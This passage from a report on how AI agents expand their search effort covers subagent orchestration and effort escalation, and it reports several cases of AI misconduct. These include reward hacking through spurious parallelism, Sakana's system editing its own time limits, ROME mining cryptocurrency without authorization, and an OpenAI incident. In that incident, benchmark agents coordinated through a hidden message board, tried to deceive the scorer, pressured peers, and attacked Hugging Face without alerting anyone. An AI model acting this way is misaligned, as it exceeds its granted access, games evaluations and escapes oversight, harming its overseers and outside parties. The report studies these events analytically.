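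Reading the code also does not always reveal what measure determined the final answer. In one ReASearch run on competition mathematics, the agent went through 16 candidate prompts, then submitted a new, unvalidated prompt instead of the one with the best validation score. The new prompt combined parts of earlier ones that the agent judged likely to generalize. It scored 52.0% on the test questions, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score, a difference of four answers out of 150. The validation score was explicit in the code, but the agent made its final choice by reasoning in text, without a written formula.

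## Agents that start subagents and copies of themselves

A program that an agent writes can search quickly, but it compares only the options its code defines. A subagent can also read web pages, write its own programs and change its approach when something fails. It often runs the same model, with the same trained parameters, as the agent that started it, and in that sense it is a copy. The copy does not see everything the first agent has read, and it usually has its own limit on steps or tokens. An agent can therefore enlarge its search budget many times over by starting subagents with a few short tool calls.

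### How delegation works

Suppose a delivery company needs the opening hours of 24 customers before it can plan the van's route. An *orchestrator* is an agent whose main work is to divide a task among subagents and combine their results. It might proceed like this:

1. Divide the task, for example into four batches of six customers.
2. Write instructions for each subagent, including the addresses, the delivery date and the form the answer should take.
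3. Choose a model and tools for each one. Looking up opening hours takes a web search but probably not the most expensive model.
4. Start the subagents. Those that do not need each other's results can run at the same time.
5. Compare and combine the answers, and start another round if something is missing.

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes any subagent by its instructions, context, tools and model. The orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or submit the final answer. Each subagent sees only the context that the orchestrator passes on, which keeps out distracting material but may also leave out a fact the subagent needs.

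*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth choice, the number of steps a subagent may take, so one model sets another's search budget. A subagent that gets stuck can pause and request changes. In one example, a subagent had to find the population of Greenland given in Wikipedia at the start of 2021. After 26 searches and page visits, it requested access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a code tool, example code and a budget of 15 steps, and the subagent found the figure with its next tool call.

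### When extra copies help

Suppose a subagent looks up the hours of 24 customers and gets each one right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The chance that all 24 are right is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. If a second, equally accurate subagent looks up every customer separately, and the orchestrator can recognize the right answer whenever either subagent finds it, each customer's hours are right 99% of the time and the whole list is right about 79% of the time.

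If the orchestrator cannot tell which of two conflicting answers is right and picks one at random, it is still right only 90% of the time. If both subagents read the same outdated web page, they make the same mistake, and the second one uses more compute without improving the answer. Copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes. For example, the trained shopping model that Oh and colleagues tested failed some tasks in all 128 attempts, and running 128 copies of it would not have solved those tasks.

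Repeated attempts at one problem also have diminishing returns. Each doubling of the number of copies adds about one bit, so 300 copies add about eight bits to what one achieves. Dividing a large task among subagents can add far more. Suppose the company has ten depots, each with its own van and customers, and each of ten subagents finds a route among the best 1 in 1,024 for a different depot. The fraction of all route combinations that do at least as well at every depot is (1/1,024)¹⁰, which gives 100 bits. If all ten subagents sampled routes for the same depot, they would add only about three bits to what one of them achieves.

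A single agent could plan for the ten depots in turn and reach the same 100 bits, but it would take about ten times as long. Subagents make a wide search like this faster, but they improve its result mainly when a limit on time, steps or context would have stopped a single agent before it finished.

Dividing a task is riskier when its parts depend on each other. If two subagents each plan half of one van's route, the best place to cross between the halves depends on both, so the combined route can be poor even if each half is planned well. Changing circumstances cause similar trouble. Feng and colleagues tested several systems on GAIA2, a set of assistant tasks in which new events, such as a reply to an email, occur while the agent is working. AutoAgents, which designs its team before the work begins, solved 19–20% of the tasks, depending on the model, while a single agent with the same models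 solved 34–47%. AutoAgents solved none of the tasks whose requirements changed partway through.

But copies can also work together on closely connected parts of a project. Zhang describes how sixteen parallel copies of Claude built a C compiler of about 100,000 lines over roughly 2,000 sessions.

### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described the agents behind Research, a Claude feature that searches the web and a user's documents. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided each question among subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's internal tests, this system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. It did better, for example, when asked for the board members of a long list of companies, a task that divides easily because each company's board can be searched for independently.

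The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, reports that agents in general use about four times as many tokens as a chat, so the team used nearly four times as many as a typical agent.

Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic attributed the gains mainly to using enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure is therefore good evidence that a larger search budget helped, but not that a team does better than one agent with the same budget. There is some reason to expect that a team would do better, because a single agent's context eventually fills up, and in the tests of coding agents with 100 million tokens, several separate runs beat one long run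 with the same total.

### Training Kimi K2.5 to delegate

Developers can get a model to delegate just by describing the tools in its instructions, or they can train it to delegate. The best-documented commercial example of such training is Agent Swarm, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced with its Kimi K2.5 model in January 2026. It was the only commercial system in Zhang's survey whose developers had disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot's Kimi Team described the method in the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), published that February.

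The Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator and ran the subagents on fixed, saved versions of the model. When all the agents learn from one result, it is hard to tell which of them caused it, because the answer may be right despite a subagent's mistake or wrong despite good work by most of the agents. With fixed subagents, the orchestrator can treat their replies like the output of any other tool. The Kimi Team began with small subagents to save compute, then switched to larger ones.

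The reward for a task x with solution y was

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards starting subagents, and r_finish rewards completed subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much r_parallel and r_finish count.

The extra reward for starting subagents addresses *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing all the work itself. A model that is new to delegation may divide tasks badly and get worse results than it would alone. Training on results would then make delegation rarer, so the model would have few chances to improve.

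Rewarding an agent for starting subagents can lead to a form of reward hacking that the Kimi Team call *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without usefully dividing the task, just to collect the reward. The reward for finished subtasks discourages this, although an orchestrator could presumably still earn it by assigning trivial subtasks. The team therefore reduced the weights on both rewards to zero over the course of training, so that by the end the orchestrator was rewarded only for the result.

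Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. Removing the reward for using subagents does not penalize their use, so an agent can keep a habit it learned early as long as the habit does not harm the results.

The team also chose training tasks that favoured delegation, such as searching many independent sources, reading long documents and downloading large numbers of files. A single agent would struggle to finish these within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel. In the published tests, however, the description of the tool for starting subagents encouraged the model to launch several at once "whenever possible, to maximize performance". The test results therefore reflect instructions as well as training.

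### Counting time instead of total work

The Kimi Team limited each attempt by its *critical steps*, which measure how long the work takes when subagents run side by side. They divide an attempt into T stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ ), for t = 1, …, T

S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and S_sub,ᵢ is the number subagent i takes. Only the slowest subagent in each group counts.

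Suppose that looking up one customer's hours takes five steps, starting a group of subagents takes one, and writing up the list takes one more:

| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent looks up all 24 customers | 121 | 121 |
| 4 subagents, 6 customers each | 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 | 122 |
| 4 subagents, one with 21 customers and the others with 1 each | 1 + 105 + 1 = 107 | 122 |
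| 24 subagents, 1 customer each | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 | 122 |
| 48 subagents, 2 for each customer | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 | 242 |

The measure rewards dividing work evenly, since giving one subagent most of the customers saves little time. But going from 24 subagents to 48 nearly doubles the total work without adding any critical steps.

The Kimi Team note that creating extra subtasks brings little benefit under this measure if it does not shorten the slowest branch. However, subtasks that do not lengthen the slowest branch add no critical steps either. If a second lookup raises the chance of a correct list from 8% to 79%, as in the earlier example, the expected reward goes up and the critical steps stay the same. Even after both weights reach zero, training therefore favours adding copies whenever they improve the result, however slightly, and finish no later than the slowest existing branch. The main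 limit on this is that the orchestrator has to read the copies' replies, which takes up its context and may take extra steps.

Moonshot discouraged wasted tokens in other ways. It rewarded the model for staying within a budget during training, and it developed Toggle, a method that alternates between two phases. In one phase, when the model already solves a problem often, a correct answer earns its reward only if it is short enough. In the other, the model can use its full token limit. Toggle reduced an earlier Kimi model's output by 25–30% with almost no loss of performance. But it limits the length of each response, not the number of agents responding at once.

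### What the swarm achieved

On WideSearch, a benchmark for gathering many pieces of information, Agent Swarm raised K2.5's item-level F1 from 72.8% to 79.0%. (F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items found.) The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast, with the largest speedup at the highest score tested. On the company's own benchmark, designed for tasks that divide well, the swarm raised K2.5's score from 41.6% to 58.3%.

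The largest gain was on BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions, where the score rose from 60.6% with a single agent to 78.4% with the swarm. But the single agent automatically failed any question on which it ran out of context. When the scaffold instead deleted the agent's history each time it grew too long, a single agent scored 74.9%. This change closed about four-fifths of the gap, although *Kimi K2.5* reports that the swarm needed substantially fewer critical steps.

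The swarm could also do much more work in total. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take only 15 steps, but each subagent could take up to 100, so ten subagents could take 1,000. The published comparisons do not hold total work constant, so it is hard to separate the benefit of dividing a task from that of a larger search budget.

An example in the technical report includes both useful and doubtful delegation. A user asked for a web page about a complete play-through of a video game, recorded as about 24 hours of video in 32 files. The orchestrator started 32 subagents, one for each file. This division was sensible because each file could be analysed separately. The orchestrator's reasoning also mentioned an instruction file that called for parallel subagents on large videos. It then started nine more subagents to extract short clips. For at least one clip, the subagent's instructions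 already contained the complete command to run, so a short script could probably have extracted all nine.

Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, can use larger swarms than K2.5. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives its limits as 300 subagents at once and more than 4,000 tool calls per task. Zhang lists up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5. At full size, each subagent gets about 15 steps in K2.5 and 13 in K2.6, so the larger budget allows more subagents but not more steps for each one. A swarm task uses several times as much of a subscriber's credit as an ordinary agent task.

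In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, 20 subagents each wrote an alternative ending to a novel in a different literary style. This produces more options, but optimization begins only when someone compares them. A reader who picks the best of the 20 adds about four bits of optimization.

### Orchestrators that count cost

Ruan and colleagues define the orchestrator's objective as

maximize E[ success − λ · cost ]

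where success is 1 or 0 and cost can include tokens, tool calls, time or money. If λ is zero, an extra subagent is worthwhile however small its chance of helping. To reduce costs, they had a model repeatedly rewrite the orchestrator's instructions after examining its results and expenses. On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, this cut the average cost by 18.5% and slightly raised the success rate.

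Training a model to weigh the drawbacks of starting a subagent is harder because an ordinary training run includes only one course of action. If the orchestrator starts a subagent, there is no record of what would have happened without it. Zhang points out that comparing averages across runs does not solve this, since runs with and without subagents usually differ in other ways.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, get around the problem by branching. Their orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, then plans which subtasks can run in parallel and which need earlier results. During training, the system returns to a point in a run, samples different goals or plans from there, and carries each one through to an answer. It can then compare the costs of decisions that share the same history:

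R_cost = (average cost of the alternatives − cost of this decision) ÷ standard deviation of their costs

A decision earns a positive cost reward if it turns out cheaper than the average alternative. Separate rewards cover success and whether the plan can run at all. To measure the effect of the cost reward, the researchers trained another orchestrator without it:

| Tasks | Score with cost reward | Tokens per task | Score without it | Tokens per task |
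|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.3% | 6,200 | 50.6% | 11,300 |
| Simulated household and shopping tasks | 66.5% | 3,300 | 65.1% | 5,700 |
| Research questions | 14.2% | 10,400 | 13.5% | 12,900 |

When trained only on success and valid plans, without the cost reward, the orchestrator used 24–82% more tokens and did slightly worse. This is a clear case of *effort escalation*, the use of more search, agents or resources than the required result needs. The result comes from small models with 7 billion parameters, and the token counts cover only what the subagents wrote, with tokens from more expensive models counting for more.

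The full system achieved 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per token as the best competing system. Whether it learned to favor the cheaper of two available models depended on the task. During training, the share of calls to that model rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on the household tasks, where the stronger model was presumably worth its price.

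Many of the teams above cost more than a single agent, but an orchestrator can save money even without a reward for doing so. Feng and colleagues trained their orchestrator with a loss that includes only success and feedback from subagents, not cost. Even before this training, their system solved 55.5% of GAIA2 tasks with one of the models tested, compared with 44.5% for a single agent, and cost 36% less per task. They attribute the savings to the subagents' smaller contexts and tool sets, and to correcting unsuitable instructions before the subagents wasted work on them.

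### Orchestrators that can call themselves

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin et al., 2025) trains a model with 7 billion parameters to direct much stronger ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, a model to carry it out, and a list of the earlier answers that model receives. The training reward is 0 if the plan cannot be parsed, 0.5 if the final answer is wrong and 1 if it is right. The reward does not penalize calls to other models, so only the five-step limit restrains the cost.

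The Conductor learned to call other models for independent attempts, plans and checks. It averaged 77.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single model in its pool. The Conductor is much weaker than the models it directs, which matters for the argument from limited search. A modest policy can produce strong results if it calls the right models, so tests of the policy alone may greatly underestimate the whole system.

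Another version of the model can select itself as one of the workers. When called this way, it receives its earlier plan and the latest answer, then either returns that answer or plans another round. The researchers trained this behavior by triggering one such call in half of the training examples. They could then allow more calls at runtime, which gave them another way to increase the search budget. A fixed maximum prevents the model from calling itself forever.

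These calls happen one after another, so the maximum keeps the total work fairly predictable. If each agent instead started three copies of itself, four levels of copies would contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 copies, even though no agent had started more than three.

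## Agents that obtain compute or help they were not given

An orchestrator normally starts subagents with a tool its developers supplied, within limits they set. But an agent may also find compute or other agents that nobody assigned to its task.

Suppose the van's owner gives a planning agent two hours on one processor, and the route still looks poor after an hour. The agent can *use* the rest of its budget by searching for the second hour, *request* another ten hours from the owner, or *take* more compute without asking, for example by finding a password for the company's accounting server and running the search there.

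In the first two cases, the owner decides how much the agent searches, although an owner who approves every request barely limits it. An agent that takes resources without permission removes the owner from that decision. The upper bound given earlier on the chance of choosing an extreme strategy rises in proportion to the number of proposals, and an owner who is asked to approve a larger search can consider that risk first. If the agent takes over servers, the number of proposals depends on which machines it can reach, and nobody can calculate the bound in advance.

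Agents that can seize computers are a serious problem for the claim that a search budget limits an agent. If the original budget is enough for an agent to find a way to seize computers, the agent can then use them to search for other drastic strategies beyond that budget.

Help from other agents is also a resource. Persuading another agent to work on the route has much the same effect as taking that agent's processor time.

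### Two earlier cases

In August 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. When some experiments exceeded the time limit Sakana had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, its code kept relaunching itself until a person stepped in.

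Sakana observed the edits, but the idea that the model wanted more time is only an inference. Programmers often raise a time limit after a timeout error, so a model could make that edit from habit. The relaunching looks more like a programming mistake, since it multiplied processes without doing any useful search.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on an agent called ROME, describes a more serious case. A firewall at Alibaba's cloud service flagged suspicious traffic from the ROME team's training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a faulty configuration or an outside attacker. They then compared the times of the alerts with their own records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions responsible. It had diverted graphics processors to mining and,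 in another instance, opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine. It had not been asked to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

The researchers interpret these events as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but they do not identify any purpose that the mining served. It is also unclear which model was responsible, because they attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning but describe it in a section about training data, which they produced by running several different models.

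Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the episode to "convergent instrumental goals", which are aims, such as gaining resources, that would help with almost any objective. The reported observations do not show that the agent had such an aim. Mining took processors away from training, and the researchers do not report that the agent spent any proceeds on more search. The case is good evidence that an agent can take compute without being told to, but weak evidence that it would do so to optimize harder.

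### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The largest and best-documented case happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated it on OpenAI's premises. They published their findings the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), and OpenAI published its own technical report.

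OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. Each agent had its own task and budget, and some budgets allowed several days of work. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the incident ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

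The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible as written, because the specified weakness cannot produce the required result. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had answered correctly. Both figures could be right, since a model might get a correct answer to an impossible task by an unintended route.

Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for other ways to pass. Some found they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the group gained access to parts of the company's internal systems.

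Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had solved, so a task in that group was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one outside it.

The 1,200 agents that reached the board were at most a few percent of those OpenAI had started, but more than 90% of the 533 active on it around the start of the attack joined in.

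OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. A longer run also gives an agent more chances to come across the board, so this finding does not show that a larger budget made agents more willing to break the rules. Either way, a larger budget made an agent more likely to find resources beyond that budget.

### How the agents pooled their effort

By working together, the agents could put more effort into one problem without raising their own token limits. Those limits had restricted the effort spent on each problem only while the agents worked separately. If 1,200 agents with equal budgets work on one problem, it gets 1,200 times as much effort as it would from one agent. With independent sampling, that would add only about ten bits of optimization, but these agents also divided the work and used one another's results.

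The agent that set up the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which began directing the work of hundreds of others. This second agent noted that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and assigned agents to different approaches. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that Wijk and colleagues examined, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the second agent. It was in effect an orchestrator, but OpenAI had not given it these agents to direct, and they were free to refuse.

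Sharing discoveries also greatly reduced the amount of search agents had to do. The founding agent had worked for hours before it posted its first request for help. Agents that joined later could read and immediately use what it and others had learned. This resembles amortization, except that the agents stored the results in shared files instead of in a model's parameters.

An agent working alone could not have run some experiments, whatever its budget. Its run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not learn from how the system scored that answer. A group could learn from the scoring if one agent submitted early and arranged for information to reach the others. In Demski's terms, submitting was a control problem for each agent because it had only one attempt. The group made submitting more like selection by using individual runs as trials.

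These experiments could make an agent fail its own task. Recruiters therefore looked for agents that had little budget left, and sometimes pressured them. Other volunteers thought the scorer would reject them anyway because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating. One such agent still had a very large budget, but agreed to end its run after others urged it to, because it thought its chances were already close to zero. Several agents crashed or disabled their own runs in other experiments. But the agent that first proposed one type of experiment withdrew shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

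Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. However, they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The group was looking for a general way to deceive the scorer but did not find one during the period they studied.

Most of this work was also unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They continued because they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version apparently didn't check this, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. This was effort escalation on a huge scale, although their mistaken belief about the scorer explains much of it.

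The agents also ran code on outside machines, including one that another company's customer had rented. The two accounts mostly describe these machines as routes to the internet and private data, not as extra processing power for a search. The main resource the agents gained without permission was one another's work.

### Why so many agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers. An agent could have several reasons:

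| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. Both were meant to help them pass the evaluation. The interest in infrastructure and credentials is the closest to a general desire for resources, but the count does not show whether agents valued them for anything beyond the evaluation.

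The investigators also describe agents as inclined to help peers. Agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or possibly unethical, but this seldom stopped them. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

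The agents sometimes asked one another for permission. In one case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use, but it asked the group first and dropped the idea when another agent objected. This shows some restraint, but it was not a request in the sense used above, because the other agents had no authority to grant permission. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person to what was happening, and only a handful that considered it.

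Training may explain much of the cooperation. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among subagents through an official tool. It found that some models had occasionally learned during training to communicate through improvised channels when that tool was unavailable, and it believes they were generalizing from training with the tool. An agent might therefore join a group out of learned habit, without working out that a larger group could search harder.

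Outcome rewards also taught agents to take access they had not been given. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post but could not do so through the interface. It gave itself wider control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during part of the training that contributed to the research model.

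The behaviour also depended on the scaffold and instructions. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the scaffold and instructions from the company's coding product.

### How far the investigation could go

The account of motives is less certain than the counts of messages and participants. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript, which may have made the agents' reasons look better or their coordination more impressive. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully.

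The investigators could not run new tests on the research model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their agreement with OpenAI also ruled out examining how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, so they did not test the researcher's explanation. They studied agents that had used the board, so they cannot tell from their data how the many thousands of others differed.

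Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, so ending runs from outside could still limit the group's effort when individual budgets did not. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July. But according to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service.

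## Measuring whether agents use more effort than a task needs

The July 2026 incident shows that agents can put far more work into a task than it needs, but not how often this happens or which conditions cause it. Finding out requires a measure of unnecessary effort and experiments that change one condition at a time.

Two quantities make effort escalation measurable:

escalation ratio = resources used ÷ least resources that reliably reach the required result

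overrun = resources used after the agent has a sufficient result

The resources can be tokens, tool calls, processor time or money.

The word "reliably" matters because failed attempts use resources too. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) therefore compares language models by the resources they use per completed task. If each attempt uses c resources and succeeds with probability p, repeating it until it succeeds uses c/p on average. In the paper's example, one model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and another 99%. On a task with 20 steps, the models succeed in 36% and 82% of attempts, so they need about 2.8 and 1.2 attempts per success. If the less reliable model uses a tenth as much energy per step, it uses less energy per completed task when the task has 20 steps, but more when it has 60.

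### A worked example

Suppose the van's owner will accept any route under 50 kilometres. A quick search takes 1 minute and finds such a route 10% of the time. A better search takes 4 minutes and succeeds 80% of the time. An agent can measure each route and repeat either search until it succeeds, which takes 10 minutes on average with the quick search and 5 with the better one. If nobody knows a better method, the least search time needed to reliably reach the required result is 5 minutes on average.

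Four agents might then compare like this, with times in minutes:

| What the agent does | Time to a sufficient route | Total time | Escalation ratio | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Checks the route for road closures | 4 | 6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Uses a clumsy search method | 45 | 45 | 9 | 0 |
| Keeps looking for shorter routes | 4 | 50 | 10 | 46 |

The agent that stopped at once had a ratio below 1 because its first attempt happened to succeed. The agent with the clumsy method used nine times the minimum because it was bad at finding routes, but it stopped as soon as it found one. The agent that kept looking is the clear case of effort escalation. If it drew routes at random, the extra 46 minutes added about 3.6 bits of optimization that the owner did not need.

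Whether the check for road closures was sensible depends on how much delay it could prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the route crosses a closed bridge, which would delay the driver by an hour. The check takes 2 minutes and saves up to 6 on average. If a 1% chance of that delay remains, a second check would take another 2 minutes and save at most 0.6 on average, so it would not be worth doing unless the driver's time were worth much more than the computer's.

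If the owner had asked for the shortest possible route, the long search might have been what they wanted. A vague request can also lead to extra work that a clearer one would avoid. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that careful task descriptions can substantially reduce token use on some coding tasks.

The scaffold, the software around the model, is another possible cause of extra effort. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) gave the same tasks to two complete agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot. On 23 tasks measured in detail, OpenClaw typically took about three times as long as NanoBot and reached 19 times the peak memory, yet each system fully completed 26% of the tasks. Much of a gap like this can come from the scaffold, so it is weak evidence of what the model chose to do.

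### Counting calls is not enough

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, developed a score for the efficiency of agents that book car rides for users. For each of 58 tasks, people played the agent's part, and the median numbers of tool calls and messages they used became the reference. An agent that fails gets zero. One that succeeds gets

U = λ_tool^(excess tool calls) × λ_turn^(excess messages)

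where each λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the excess is whatever goes beyond the reference. To set the two penalties, the researchers showed people pairs of successful conversations and asked which was more efficient. The fitted penalty for an extra message was about twice that for an extra tool call.

On new tasks, the score predicted people's preferences 90.6% of the time when the conversations differed in the number of messages. When they differed only in tool calls, it did no better than chance, and people also agreed least with one another. A count of tool calls cannot separate waste from checking that may improve the result. For example, an agent that looks up travel times to several pickup points makes more calls than one that guesses, but it may find a better place to meet the driver.

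### What a good test needs

In a good test, the owner would first tell the agent what result is enough, for example that any route under 50 kilometres will do and that a shorter one has no extra value. The agent would also have access to 20 idle processors, with a stated price for each minute of use.

In one condition, a single processor can find a sufficient route within minutes, so the other 19 are unnecessary. In another, the limit is 42 kilometres, and a single processor is unlikely to find a route that short in time. An agent that adjusts its effort to the task will use the other 19 processors only for the 42-kilometre limit. One that uses all 20 in both conditions is using more effort than the first needs, and one that leaves the 19 idle in both is using too little for the second. Doubling the number of idle processors would also show whether the agent's effort depends on the task or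 on how many processors are available.

Each condition needs many runs because the same agent's effort on a task varies a lot from run to run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 coding tasks four times. On average, a model's most expensive run on a task used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest.

No study so far has all of these features, but several have some of them.

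### Extra effort on easy tasks

Agents often use tools when they have little need to. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a small model made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Instructions that discouraged tool use reduced these calls, but also reduced calls on hard tasks where the models needed them. The excess was milder in *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), where agents took 3.47 steps on average on questions that combine two facts, although two searches are enough for many of them. The extra steps often repeated an earlier question in different words.

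Training can remove much of this excess. In one example from *CARE-PO* (2026), three versions of an agent answered the same question correctly with 15, 3 and 7 tool calls. The researchers trained models of three sizes to make fewer calls, with two settings for each size. Five of the six resulting agents made fewer calls than the original model and succeeded more often. The sixth succeeded equally often with 58.6% fewer calls. Results were less uniform on other sets of questions, where the middle-sized model lost some accuracy.

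Effort settings provide a more controlled comparison because the model, task and scaffold stay the same. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on mathematics, science questions, command-line tasks and software engineering. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, and for which low effort was therefore enough, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

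Most of the increases that Sun and colleagues describe for agents were smaller. On the command-line tasks, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. On software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and the agent called the model 28.4 times per task instead of 14.7. They conclude that a higher setting works more like a multiplier on all computation than like a larger limit that the agent uses only when necessary.

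Some of the extra work was checking. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest level and 12.3 at the highest. More checking did not always help. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the official test at low effort but failed it at the highest effort, after reporting that its answer met a numerical requirement.

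Higher effort also made GPT-5.6 Sol much more likely to find and use a shortcut. The original software benchmark accidentally left the correct fixes in the project's history, and the agent read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort.

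Turning reasoning off did not reliably save effort. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls on tasks it always solved, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and the total cost was 4.6 times as high. Limiting one kind of search can therefore lead an agent to use more of another.

To estimate how much effort is enough, Sun and colleagues started GPT-5.6 Sol at its lowest effort level and switched to the highest only if an outside check found the answer wrong. On command-line tasks, the model succeeded 88.6% of the time with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest level, and the cost was 17.4% lower. The higher success rate comes partly from having a second attempt. The savings are still good evidence that high effort is often unnecessary, although the method requires a reliable way to check answers.

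The experimenters chose the effort level, so the agents were partly following that setting. The results show that agents adapt their effort poorly to easy tasks, but they don't show that agents would choose a high setting themselves.

### More code without better models

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied more open-ended work in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*. They used data from a word game in which players exchange letters over a network. Two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, had to write a statistical model that predicted each player's next action or a program that simulated whole games. The study varied the effort level, the amount of training data and the measure the agent had to optimize. Of the 144 runs, 140 were valid.

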